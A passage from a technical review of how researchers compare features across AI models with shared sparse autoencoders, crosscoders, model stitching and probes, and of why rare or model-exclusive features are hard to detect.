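| Llama-3.2 | 0.807 | 0.794 | 0.399 | 0.438 |
| OLMo-2 | 0.812 | 0.795 | 0.262 | 0.279 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.868 | 0.821 | 0.246 | 0.293 |
| Mean | 0.831 | 0.803 | 0.274 | 0.330 |

On average, the shared dictionary explains 96.6% as much variance as the dedicated ones, but the KL divergence rises by 20% on average and by 66% for Qwen3. Some of what the shared dictionary misses therefore affects the model's predictions more than its share of the variance suggests.

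These scores don't show that the models share anything, because each model has its own full encoder and decoder. Four unrelated dictionaries with their latents numbered at random would score 0.831. In another early test, Ognev and colleagues removed the error terms for reconstructing one model from another. The models still reached about 94% of their dedicated scores, but the variance explained across models fell from 0.602 to 0.042.

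Better evidence comes from correlating each latent's activations between pairs of models on the same text. With each model running alone, SharedSAE's median correlation was 0.785, compared with 0.428 for the best matches between separately trained dictionaries. But two dictionaries trained on the same Qwen3 model from different seeds reached only 0.77, so noise could again explain much of the mismatch between separate dictionaries.

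The models also tend to use the same latents on the same token. When each model independently selects 128 latents for a typical token, 59 are common to all four models, compared with about 3 expected by chance. These 59 alone explain 0.725 of the variance, and adding the other 69 raises this only to 0.803.

### Latents that only one model uses

To measure how many models use a latent, Ognev and colleagues count the tokens $n_m$ on which each model selects it alone, and calculate

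$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_m n_m\right)^2}{\sum_m n_m^2}$$

If all four models select a latent 1,000 times, $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 4. If three do and the fourth never does, it is 3. If one model selects it 970 times and the others 10 times each, it is 1.06. Most latents scored close to 4. However, the measure does not reflect whether the models select the latent on the same tokens, and a high score is easy to get by chance. On two measures of this kind, the shared dictionary scored 3.88 and 3.90, while randomly regrouping latents with similar frequencies gave 3.65 and 3.43.

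The team then looked for latents that only one model used on at least 0.1% of tokens. They found 1,397 in a sample of 20,000 tokens, but only 305 of these (22%) still qualified in a sample of 100,000. In the smaller sample, the cut-off was 20 tokens, so a latent with 22 uses in one model and 18 in another would count as one-sided. The larger sample had 1,144 one-sided latents, including some that hadn't qualified in the smaller one.

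Most of these latents still had strongly correlated activations across models when all four models selected latents jointly. Only 66 had a correlation that was below 0.2 or could not be calculated. For these, the team removed the selection step and checked whether the other models' encoders responded at all on the 50 tokens where each latent was strongest. Another model responded clearly for 41 latents and weakly for one. The remaining 24, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in only one model, which was Gemma for 21 of them.

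Ognev and colleagues don't report what these 24 latents respond to. They could represent concepts that only Gemma has, or they could be a side effect of Gemma's activations having such a different scale. The 24 are also an incomplete count of the features that the models don't share, because the search left out 19,190 latents, 59% of the dictionary, that no model used on at least 0.1% of tokens. A separate analysis found 925 latents, most of them rare, whose activations were almost uncorrelated between models. Typically two or three models used each of these, so the same latent may represent different things in different models.

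The training method can also create one-sided latents. Ognev and colleagues trained SPARC, an earlier kind of shared dictionary with a different selection rule, on the same four models. When each model ran alone, OLMo used 31,097 latents and Gemma only 7,719. In SharedSAE, each of the four models used between 24,328 and 24,964 latents. From the SPARC counts alone, a researcher could have concluded that Gemma lacks three quarters of OLMo's features.

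### Vision models and the features found only in DINOv2

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trains one dictionary of 6,144 latents on three models that differ more in what they were trained to do. ViT was trained to classify photographs, SigLIP to match images with captions, and DINOv2 to represent different crops of an image consistently, without labels. At each training step, one randomly chosen model's encoder produces the latent activations, and each model's decoder is trained to reconstruct that model's activations from them.

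Sharing a dictionary reduced the explained variance more here than with the language models. The shared dictionary explained 0.77 of the variance for DINOv2, 0.61 for SigLIP and 0.59 for ViT, compared with about 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 for separate dictionaries.

Thasarathan and colleagues found that the more important latents tended to be more universal. They measured universality by how often a latent was active in all three models on the same patch of an image, and importance by the squared length of its average contribution to the reconstruction. The correlation was 0.63, or 0.89 among latents that were active in all three models together at least 1,000 times. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a latent that is active more often has a larger average contribution and more chances to be active in all three models at once. A fairer measure is the share of a latent's activations that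 occur in all three models together, which was mostly above 50% for the 100 or so most important latents and fell gradually after that.

The team also matched the shared dictionary's latents one-to-one with those of a dictionary trained separately on each model. At a cosine threshold of 0.5, 23% of latents matched for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for ViT. Thasarathan and colleagues take the low overlap as a sign that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. That may be right, but they didn't run the same-model control, so some of the mismatch could be noise.

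A few latents were active almost exclusively in one model. The DINOv2 latents responded to converging perspective lines, scenes tilted to the left or right, objects at different depths, and the corners and top faces of boxes. The SigLIP latents often combined an object with its written form, such as the shape of a star and the word "star". Both sets fit the models' training, which rewards consistency between views of the same image in DINOv2 and links images to text in SigLIP.

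In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) used a different method, giving the same three models one shared dictionary and a private dictionary each, and reached a similar result. DINOv2's private latents again responded to geometry and spatial patterns, SigLIP's to visual categories tied to language, and ViT's to textures and shapes that distinguish one class from another. This makes it less likely that DINOv2's geometric features are an artifact of one training method, although both teams identified them by looking at selected images.

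The amount that counts as shared depends on which models are included and on a setting that Zhu and Luo had to tune by trial and error. Their shared dictionary explained about 0.54 of the variance on its own and 0.60 together with the private dictionaries. When they added SigLIP to a set of three other models, the shared part fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and the private part rose from 0.12 to 0.16.

Even in the shared part, models may often use different latents from the shared dictionary for the same image. With four models, Zhu and Luo used the shared part to search for one model's representation of an image among another model's representations of 5,000 images. The right image was among the top 50 only 21% of the time, compared with 1% by chance.

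### Agreement that comes from the training

A shared dictionary can make models look more alike than they are, because its training rewards agreement. Suppose model A has a feature for legal citations. If model B's activations contain enough information to detect citations, B's encoder can learn to activate the same latent, even if B has no single direction for them. Ognev and colleagues use three signs of sharing, and they acknowledge that their training directly rewards two of them, the use of the same latents and the correlation of their activations. They ran several checks to find out how much this matters.

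Running each model alone rules out agreement that comes only from selecting latents jointly. SPARC fails this check because its median correlation drops from 0.937 with joint selection to zero when each model runs alone, while SharedSAE's falls only from 0.90 to 0.785. SharedSAE's encoders could still have learned to agree during training.

The team also trained dictionaries on three of the models, froze them and fitted only a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. On average, this explained 97.9% as much of the fourth model's variance as its own dictionary did, and the fourth model's latents correlated with those of the other three as strongly as before. Because the fourth model had no influence on the frozen dictionaries, this is good evidence that the latents aren't specific to one set of models. But the new encoder still learned from the latents that the other three selected, so this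 check doesn't fully remove the reward for agreement.

The third sign of sharing is that a latent has the same meaning in every model. This evidence is more independent because training never optimises for it. The team used a language model to describe 100 latents and scored how clearly each description identified its latent. Only 17.2% passed a strict clarity threshold in at least one model. For those, clarity averaged 0.85 out of 1 across the four models. In another test, the team generated a separate description from each model's strongest examples, and all four descriptions agreed for 88 of 90 latents. However, the team chose most of these latents because they were widely used and well correlated, so the result doesn't apply to the whole dictionary.

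Latents with the same meaning can still have different effects. Scores for how clearly a description fits a latent correlated at 0.93 between models, but scores for whether changing the latent produced the described behaviour correlated at only 0.37.

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, train for agreement between models before they train a dictionary. They fit an adapter for each model that maps its activations into a common space of 3,072 dimensions. The loss pulls together different models' activations on the same text and pushes apart those on different texts. They then train a single sparse autoencoder on the common space. On the same text, two models' sets of 32 active latents have an average Jaccard overlap (the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.59 to 0.61, compared with about 0.001 by chance. An overlap of 0.6 means that 24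 of the 32 latents are the same. OLMo-2-7B, which they added after training the dictionary, overlapped with the others just as much.

However, these models had already passed a compatibility test. Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map between each candidate and Llama-3.2-3B, then measured how often the map could pick out the matching text from 4,096 options. For four candidates, it succeeded at least 98% of the time. For the other five, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B, it succeeded less than 5% of the time, and the team rejected them. The overlap of 0.6 therefore describes models that were already easy to align. Even for these models, the shared dictionary increased next-token prediction error two to six times as much as separate dictionaries did.

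### Rare features and variance explained

All these checks examine latents in the dictionary, so they can't reveal a feature that has no latent. Variance explained is a poor way to detect such a feature. Suppose each token has 128 active features of equal strength, all in perpendicular directions. A feature that is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens then accounts for about $p/128$ of the variance. For a feature active on one token in 100,000, this is about 0.00000008. If Gemma had a thousand such features and the shared dictionary missed them all, its variance explained would fall by less than 0.0001.

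Training also does little to make the dictionary include them. As with crosscoders, the loss favours shared latents, by up to four to one with four models. Many value-relevant features, such as those for refusing a request, could easily be this rare in educational web text.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that a dictionary can explain most of the variance in activations while missing most of the features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, whose frequencies ranged from about one token in 16 to one in 300,000, and trained four types of dictionary on them, each with 3,200 latents. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. TopK, the type that SharedSAE builds on, recovered 43%. In every case, almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

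A few very large activations can make the problem worse, because in some models they put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that a dictionary for such a model can explain 99.96% of the total variance and still miss 33% of the variance in the other directions. Ognev and colleagues found no such outliers at the layers they used, so they don't distort the main scores, but the problem of rare features remains.

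One-sided latents had little effect on the score in the team's own results. Removing all of a model's one-sided latents changed its variance explained by only about 0.001, and these were common enough to pass the 0.1% cut-off. The team acknowledge that their scores give little weight to rare tokens. They found some rare latents that all four models share, including one for the word "free" that was active on 50 of 100,000 tokens, so the dictionary can represent rare features. But they found these latents by looking for agreement, so the latents are not evidence about rare features that only one model has.

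A more direct test would plant rare concepts in only one of several artificial models and count how many get a latent in the shared dictionary. In real models, a researcher who suspects a feature is missing can compare the shared and dedicated dictionaries only on text where that feature should be active. This avoids averaging a rare feature's error over thousands of tokens where the feature is absent. Leask and colleagues used this approach for the phrase "make sure" in dictionaries of different sizes.

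## Checking whether an unmatched feature is really absent from the other model

Suppose a crosscoder trained on Llama and Qwen has a latent for floating islands that is exclusive to Llama. Qwen might still represent floating islands. The easiest check is to search the dictionary for a similar latent under another description. Stronger checks are to retrain the dictionary from new seeds, to transfer the latent's direction to Qwen and steer with it, and to train a detector for floating islands directly on Qwen's activations. Finding the feature by any of these methods is evidence that Qwen has it, but each method can miss a feature that is there.

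### Duplicates and new seeds

In Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison, both exclusive partitions had latents for some of the same concepts, such as hacking and violence. Other latents, such as one for self-harm in Qwen, had no match in the opposite exclusive partition but might have one in the shared partition. A search for a match should therefore cover the whole dictionary. Similar descriptions only roughly indicate a match, so the researcher should also check that the two latents are active on the same text.

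This check can rule out the possibility that the crosscoder has split one concept into two latents, but it can't detect a concept that has no latent of its own in the other model.

Retraining a crosscoder with new seeds can show whether a latent became exclusive by accident. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their main crosscoder from three seeds, a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) appeared in Qwen's partition all three times. One for American exceptionalism appeared in Llama's partition twice, and one for the origins of COVID-19 appeared in Qwen's only once. When a latent is missing from the exclusive partition in a new run, the researcher needs to check whether the concept has a latent elsewhere. If it has a shared latent, both models probably represent the concept. If it has no latent at all, the new run can't show whether the concept is exclusive.

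A latent that reappears in every run could still be a false exclusive, because all the runs use the same text, design and number of reserved latents. A stricter check changes the training objective. In some of their crosscoders, Shportko and colleagues put an extra penalty on exclusive latents, which pushes training to use shared latents unless exclusive ones are necessary. A latent that stays exclusive under this penalty is a better candidate for a feature the other model lacks than one that appears only without it.

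### Stitching two models together

Model stitching can test a latent without relying on the crosscoder that found it. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted a pair of maps between a layer of model A and a layer of model B:

$$T_{A\to B}(h) = P_{A\to B}\,h + b_{A\to B}, \qquad T_{B\to A}(h) = P_{B\to A}\,h + b_{B\to A}$$

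They ran the same web text through both models and trained the maps to minimise

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} = {} & \|T_{A\to B}(h_A) - h_B\|^2 + \|T_{B\to A}(h_B) - h_A\|^2 \\ & + \alpha\|T_{B\to A}(T_{A\to B}(h_A)) - h_A\|^2 + \alpha\|T_{A\to B}(T_{B\to A}(h_B)) - h_B\|^2\end{aligned}$$

averaged over tokens. The terms with $\alpha$ encourage the two maps to undo each other. For each pair of models, the team chose a layer in the smaller one and used the layer of the larger one with the highest SVCCA score.

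One way to test a linear map between two models is to run the early layers of one, map its activations into the other, and let the second model finish the computation. Mapping from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium gave a prediction loss of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium one. Mapping from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B gave a loss of 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36). A linear map can therefore lose a lot of information even between models from the same family.

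To carry a steering direction $\delta$ across, the researcher needs only the matrix. Adding $\delta$ to an activation in A changes the mapped activation by

$$T_{A\to B}(h_A + \delta) - T_{A\to B}(h_A) = P_{A\to B}\,\delta$$

and the offset $b$ cancels out. A detector follows a different rule. If $w$ detects a concept in A through the score $w \cdot h_A$, then substituting $h_A \approx P_{B\to A}h_B + b_{B\to A}$ gives the direction $P_{B\to A}^\top w$ in B.

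Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, carried directions for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Detectors carried into Gemma with the correct rule kept 86% to 91% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own detectors, while those carried with the steering rule kept at most 17%. An auditor who used the steering rule for detectors could easily conclude that Gemma lacked both concepts.

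Across all pairs, detectors kept 81% to 91% of their performance, and steering directions had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own direction. Linear maps can therefore transfer at least some common concepts between models from different developers.

### The exclusivity score

Jiralerspong and Bricken used stitching to score how exclusive a latent is:

1. They carried the latent's decoder vector into the other model with a stitching map.
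2. They steered the first model with the original vector and the second with the carried one, at 11 strengths from 0 to 10. The prompts were "What's on your mind?", "What do you want to talk about?" and "Tell me something".
3. Claude 4.1 Opus rated how similar the effects were, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical). Its instructions were to ignore incoherent text and the strength at which an effect began.
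4. They subtracted the rating from 6, so a score of 5 means that the effect didn't carry over and a score of 1 means that it carried over almost perfectly.

One example is the floating islands latent. At strength 3, Llama still answered normally. At strength 5, it described itself as a floating island resort with floating houses and a floating restaurant, and at strength 7 its output broke down into fragments about islands. Qwen never mentioned islands. At strength 5, it repeated that "the user is the user", and it later produced only punctuation. Claude rated the similarity 1, so the latent scored 5.

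Another Llama latent responded to legal language about time limits and problems. At strength 5, Llama wrote about time limits and problems the user might have, and by strength 7 it kept using the word "problem". Qwen again repeated that "the user is the user" at strength 5, but at strength 7 it produced a jumble of "the problem" and "the question". Claude rated the similarity 5, so this latent scored 1.

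The comparison used 500 shared latents and 500 exclusive latents for each model, sampled from a dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC) and from a standard one. Only latents that were alive and interpretable and had a clear effect when steered were kept. The scores of the DFC's exclusive latents were concentrated at 5, while those of the standard crosscoder had a second peak near 1. Scores for shared latents were almost the same in both. The DFC did better even though the sampling favoured the standard crosscoder, whose exclusive latents were the 500 with the most extreme relative norms for each model, while the DFC's were a random sample. This is reasonable evidence that the DFC's exclusive latents are harder to carry across. How strongly it shows that they are absent from the other model depends on how well the score measures absence.

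### Problems with the ratings and the steering

Jiralerspong and Bricken checked 25 of Claude's ratings by hand. Even if they agreed with all 25, Claude's error rate could still be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence. The rating for the legal example also looks generous, because Qwen's text mentions neither law nor time limits, and a struggling assistant might repeat "problem" anyway.

Incoherent text is a bigger problem. In the published examples, a latent's theme appears only at middle strengths, shortly before the text becomes incoherent. If Qwen becomes incoherent at a lower strength than Llama, the theme may never appear in Qwen's text, and the latent will look exclusive to Llama. Qwen ended up repeating phrases about "the user" in three of the five examples, including both of those above, so much of its response may have little to do with the particular latent.

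The offset may contribute to this. Jiralerspong and Bricken give the formula $P_{A\to B}\,d + b_{A\to B}$ for carrying a decoder vector, although the offset should cancel for a direction. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also carries steering vectors with the offset. The offset adds the same vector to every carried direction, which would push Qwen the same way whatever the latent represents. The size of the effect depends on how long $b_{A\to B}$ is compared with $P_{A\to B}\,d$.

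Sadeghi and Becker avoid some of these problems. They compare directions at strengths that change the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same small amount, so no direction has a larger effect just because it disrupts the model more. They also divide the effect of the carried direction by the effect of the target model's own direction for the concept. If the target's own direction works and the carried one doesn't, the target can represent the concept and the transfer has failed. If neither works, the researcher can't learn much from the steering test.

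### Rare directions

A stitching map minimises average error, so common features influence it far more than rare ones. Suppose two common features have perpendicular directions $u_1$ and $u_2$ in model A, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ in model B. A rare feature has the direction $u_3 = (u_1 + u_2)/\sqrt{2}$ in A, and a direction $v_3$ in B that is perpendicular to both $v_1$ and $v_2$. The fitted map will send $u_1$ to roughly $v_1$ and $u_2$ to roughly $v_2$. Because the map is linear, it must send $u_3$ to roughly $(v_1 + v_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which is perpendicular to $v_3$. Steering B along this mapped direction would produce a mixture of the two common features, and the rare feature would look exclusive to A even though both models have it.

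Superposition makes such conflicts hard to avoid. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so choosing where a linear map sends 4,096 independent directions determines the whole map. The crosscoder's dictionary has 131,072 latents, so the map can't send each latent's direction to an independently chosen destination.

Chen and colleagues ran the closest test of this problem. They steered Gemma 2 2B and 9B to answer English prompts in other languages, first with each model's own direction for a language, then with the direction carried over from the other model. The table gives the percentage of responses in the target language.

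| Language | 2B, own direction | 2B, carried from 9B | 9B, own direction | 9B, carried from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Estonian | 28 | 1 | 36 | 0 |

Directions for languages that were more common in web text tended to transfer better. Both models have a direction that makes them write Czech, but the map doesn't transfer it either way, so a Czech latent would probably get a high exclusivity score. This supports the worry about rare features but doesn't prove it, because languages differ in more than frequency. German, for instance, is also closer to English than Czech is.

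No study seems to have tested the problem on exclusivity scores. A researcher could check whether rarer latents score higher, or refit the map on text where a latent is often active and see whether its score falls. The comparison between DFCs and standard crosscoders would be more convincing if the latents in both samples were active equally often. Sadeghi and Becker found that their maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on text about the concepts they were testing. They therefore say that no pair of models in their study can be classed as sharing neither the detector nor the steering direction.

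Other ways of fitting the map might help. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation to the directions of shared concepts and tests it on concepts left out of the fit, which should reduce the influence of how often each concept occurs. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) suggests measuring the map's error later in the network, where differences that affect the output count for more.

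### Training a probe in the other model

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. To look for a floating-island feature in Qwen, a researcher would collect texts that mention floating islands and texts that don't, record Qwen's activations on them, and fit a direction that separates the two groups. The probe must also separate texts that weren't used to fit it. Because probing doesn't require a dictionary or a map, it can find a feature that is missing from both.

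The choice of direction matters here too. The simplest is the mean difference $\Delta\mu$, the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Sadeghi and Becker compared it with directions of the form

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $\Sigma$ measures how activations vary within each group. A smaller $\lambda$ gives less weight to directions along which activations vary for unrelated reasons. In Gemma, the mean difference ranked a true answer above a false one only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best adjusted direction did so 97% of the time. Yet the mean difference could still steer Gemma's answers, while in all three models the best detectors of truthfulness were weaker for steering. A researcher who tried only one direction for both jobs could wrongly conclude that a model lacked the concept.

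A successful probe shows that the information is in the activations, but the model may not use it. The probe may also have learned something easier, such as detecting mentions of Taiwan or the Party instead of CCP alignment, so the two groups of texts used to train it should cover the same subjects and differ only in stance. Steering with a direction fitted to the same texts can then test whether that direction affects what the model writes.

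### Representations and concepts

When Jiralerspong and Bricken call the CCP alignment latent exclusive to Qwen, they mean that its direction has no direct linear counterpart in Llama. Llama may still represent the concept.

Even this narrower claim goes further than the exclusivity score can support. A score of 5 shows that one particular map failed to carry the direction's effect. Llama might have its own direction for CCP alignment that the map missed, just as both Gemma models have directions for Czech. There are several other possibilities, which probes can help to tell apart:

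| Possible explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The map missed a direction that the other model has | A direction fitted in the other model detects the concept and steers it, but the carried direction doesn't |
| The concept is spread over several latents | A linear probe succeeds, and a combination of latents predicts its output much better than any single latent |
| The concept is at another layer | A linear probe fails at the layer compared but succeeds at another |
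| The representation is non-linear | Linear probes fail at every layer, but a small non-linear network succeeds on new texts |
| The concept is absent | All these probes fail with plenty of varied text, and the model can't recognise or explain the concept when asked |

Some evidence suggests that concepts can be spread out in this way. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) finds that individual features predict the output of a toxicity probe well at every layer but predict the outputs of sentiment and reasoning probes poorly.

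The choice of layer can make a steering test misleading even when a probe works. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, steering Llama towards truthful answers had about 40 times as much effect at layer 10 as at layer 28, although a probe at layer 28 still ranked true answers above false ones 94% of the time. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) finds that success in transferring a refusal direction between models depends heavily on which layers the map connects.

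Non-linear representations are the hardest to establish. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) uses a linear probe because its success shows that a concept lies along a direction, not just that the information is present somewhere. A non-linear probe is more flexible, so it may compute the concept from simpler information even if the model doesn't represent the concept itself. Training the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights would show how well it can do without anything the model learned.

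The CCP alignment latent has appeared in Qwen's partition with every seed, has no counterpart among Llama's exclusive latents and has an exclusivity score of 5. The most useful next test would be to fit a direction in Llama using texts that differ only in their stance towards the Chinese Communist Party, then steer Llama with it. If Llama then wrote in line with the Party's positions, the latent would no longer be good evidence that only Qwen has such a direction.

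## The kinds of features that stay unmatched

Checking a single latent, such as the one for CCP alignment, takes a lot of work, so it would help to know in advance which kinds of features tend to go unmatched. Researchers have looked at how complex a latent is, how often it is active, whether it responds to spelling or meaning, what topic it concerns and how deep in the model it sits. Latents for complex patterns match worst between two models, but latents for fragments of words match worst between two dictionaries trained on one model. Only the comparison between models can reveal a feature that one model has and another lacks.

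### Complex features in comparisons between models

Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M with Mamba and found that more than 30% of Pythia latents had a correlation above 0.95 with some Mamba latent. Among the pairs they inspected by hand, those with correlations close to 1 typically responded to single tokens, such as a particular word, prefix, suffix, letter, digit or punctuation mark.

To check this on more latents, they gave GPT-4o the ten text samples on which each latent was most active and asked it to score the latent's complexity:

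| Score | Meaning | Example in the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single token | An opening bracket |
| 2 | A single word, in several spellings or languages | Mentions of dogs |
| 3 | A phrase, category or sentence structure | Website addresses |
| 4 | A high-level structure | Return statements in code |
| 5 | A theme that unites varied contexts | Feelings of togetherness |

Simpler latents had higher correlations, both with Mamba and with the Pythia model trained from another seed. Most pairs of complex latents had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Very few latents scored 5 for complexity, so the results provide little evidence about the most abstract features, which probably include many value-relevant ones.

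Two models can both represent a concept even if their latents for it correlate only moderately. Wang and colleagues suggest that two complex latents can respond to the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it. Suppose two latents, one in each model, respond to apologies. Each is active on 100 tokens in a million, always at the same strength, but they share only 60 of those tokens. Their correlation is then about 0.6, so a threshold of 0.7 would leave both unmatched, although both models clearly represent apologies. Latents for a single token, such as an opening bracket, rarely have this problem because the token is either present or absent.

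The link between complexity and correlation was weaker when Wang and colleagues compared two sets of dictionaries for the same Pythia model than when they compared different models. If complex latents matched badly only because dictionaries divide up complex features inconsistently, the link should have been just as strong. Some of the effect therefore seems to come from the models, which may respond to the same complex pattern with different strengths on different examples. How much is hard to judge, because Wang and colleagues show the trend only in a plot of distributions and don't report its size.

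Latents with a best correlation below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. GPT-4o found little consistency in the text that activated them, and the researchers saw no clear pattern in most of those they inspected. These latents are more likely to be by-products of training than to represent concepts that Mamba lacks. The researchers acknowledge that their dictionaries miss some features, and that the real differences between the two architectures might lie in rare or subtle features.

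In crosscoders, by contrast, most exclusive latents are interpretable. In the screening by Jiralerspong and Bricken, 87% of Qwen's living exclusive latents and 80% of Llama's passed the interpretability test. However, this test was probably easier than the one given to GPT-4o, which had to find one consistent pattern in a latent's strongest examples. Jiralerspong and Bricken's judge had a description of the latent and only had to tell its strongest examples from random text, so a latent with two unrelated meanings could pass if the description mentioned both.

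### Rare latents and word fragments in dictionaries of one model

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the T-Tech team examined what stable and unstable latents in GPT-2 respond to. Unstable latents activated less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Stable latents were also more likely to activate strongly.

The team then had a language model, Qwen3-32B, describe the latents. They kept the descriptions that predicted reasonably well where a latent was active, and counted how many contained certain words:

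| Word in the description | Latents that reappear in under 5% of dictionaries | Latents that reappear in 5–10% | Latents that reappear in at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.2% |
| "letter" | 10.8% | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 20.5% | 32.0% |
| "construction" | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.0% |

Typical unstable latents responded to words containing "wr", "Tor" or "cran" (as in "cranberries" and "cranium"). Typical stable latents responded to the phrase "so as to", to reflexive pronouns or to words about peace and calm. The difference was clear enough that GPT-5, given only the descriptions, correctly classified 88% of a balanced test set as stable or unstable. Much of the change occurs at the lowest levels of stability. Latents that reappear in only 5–10% of dictionaries are five times as likely to have "phrase" in their description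 as those that reappear in fewer.

Some of these latents may not really be about spelling. One unstable latent was described as "partial words with double letters in the middle", but its examples included "Phys", "feat" and "iodin", which have no double letters. When a latent's examples have no clear common meaning, the language model may describe their spelling instead. If so, the word "substring" partly indicates that the latent is incoherent. Consistent with this, descriptions of stable latents received perfect scores about 4.5 times as often as descriptions of unstable ones.

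### Why the two results seem to conflict

Wang and colleagues found that the simplest latents match best, but the T-Tech team found that latents for bits of spelling match worst and latents for phrases match well. Several differences between the studies explain most of this apparent conflict.

Simple latents differ in how many tokens they respond to. Some respond to a single token, while others, such as a latent for words containing "cran", respond to a family of tokens. Dictionaries can group such families in many ways. For example, one dictionary might have separate latents for "Tor" and "Tro", while another has a single latent for both. Wang and colleagues' best pairs included prefixes and suffixes, so latents for word fragments can match well if they respond to one particular token. The T-Tech team's stable latents also included many for single words or small groups of synonyms. Both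 studies suggest that latents for particular words match well.

The similarity measure partly explains the results for phrases. The T-Tech team used the cosine of decoder vectors, so the two apology latents could count as a perfect match despite their correlation of 0.6. But Lim and colleagues' results suggest that cosine and correlation mostly agree within a model, so the lower correlations for complex latents between Pythia and Mamba are probably due in part to the models themselves.

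The type of dictionary could matter as much. Wang and colleagues used an L1 penalty, while the T-Tech team mainly used TopK. In the T-Tech team's tests on GPT-2, L1 dictionaries had almost no unstable latents, so Wang and colleagues' dictionaries may have contained few of the unstable spelling latents found in TopK dictionaries.

The role of rarity is the least certain. A latent that is active on 0.18% of tokens would be active about 1,800 times in Wang and colleagues' sample of a million, enough for a reliable correlation. Rarity could still matter during training, because a dictionary gains less from learning a rare latent, and some of the single tokens in Wang and colleagues' best pairs, such as punctuation marks and digits, are very common. But neither study reports complexity and frequency for the same latents. A researcher could separate their effects without training new language models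 by using both correlation and decoder cosine to compare latents that are equally common but differ in complexity.

### Matched latents by topic

If features for some topics were much harder to match than others, value-relevant features might be among them, but there is little evidence on this. Lan and colleagues compared groups of latents for several everyday categories. They had GPT-4 list words related to each category, removed words with other common meanings, and put a latent in the category if one of the remaining words was among its five strongest tokens. They then used SVCCA to measure how similarly the two models arranged the matched latents in each category. As a baseline, they shuffled the pairs within each category 1,000 times.

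The table gives the results for layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, and for layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B and layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Category | Pythia latents | Pythia score | Pythia shuffled | Gemma latents | Gemma score | Gemma shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 51 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
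| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 36 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

All six categories scored significantly above the shuffled pairs for Pythia, and all but countries did for Gemma. The p-value for countries was 0.07, meaning that about 7% of the shuffles scored at least as high as the real pairs.

This probably reflects the small number of latents. Countries had only 21 in the Gemma comparison, and their score of 0.39 was higher than the 0.30 for nature, which passed the test with 51. In a small group, even shuffled pairs can line up quite well by chance, so the shuffled scores rise as the groups shrink. Countries also passed a second Gemma test, which compared them with random groups of the same number of latents, and they had one of the highest scores for Pythia. There is little reason to think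 that the two Gemma models represent countries in unusually different ways.

For the same reason, the scores can't be used to rank topics. The score of 0.83 for emotions comes from 24 latents, so it isn't directly comparable with the score of 0.59 for time, which comes from 228. On the stricter measure, which compares the distances between latents, the Pythia scores were 0.46 for emotions and between 0.09 and 0.22 for the other five categories. A separate group for month names scored 0.76.

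A more serious limitation is that these scores, like the overall SVCCA scores, cover only latents that already have a match. For the Pythia models, only 13 of the 49 words on the emotion list appear among the strongest tokens of the matched latents. "Fear", "guilt" and "shame" are missing. They may have been too rare in the 30,000 tokens of text, the dictionaries may have lacked latents for them, or the filters may have removed the pairs. The most common words in the emotion group were "pain" and "free", and "free" often has nothing to do with emotion. Lan and colleagues don't report what share of latents in each category go unmatched, which researchers would need to know to tell whether topic affects matching.

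### Ordinary topics among exclusive latents

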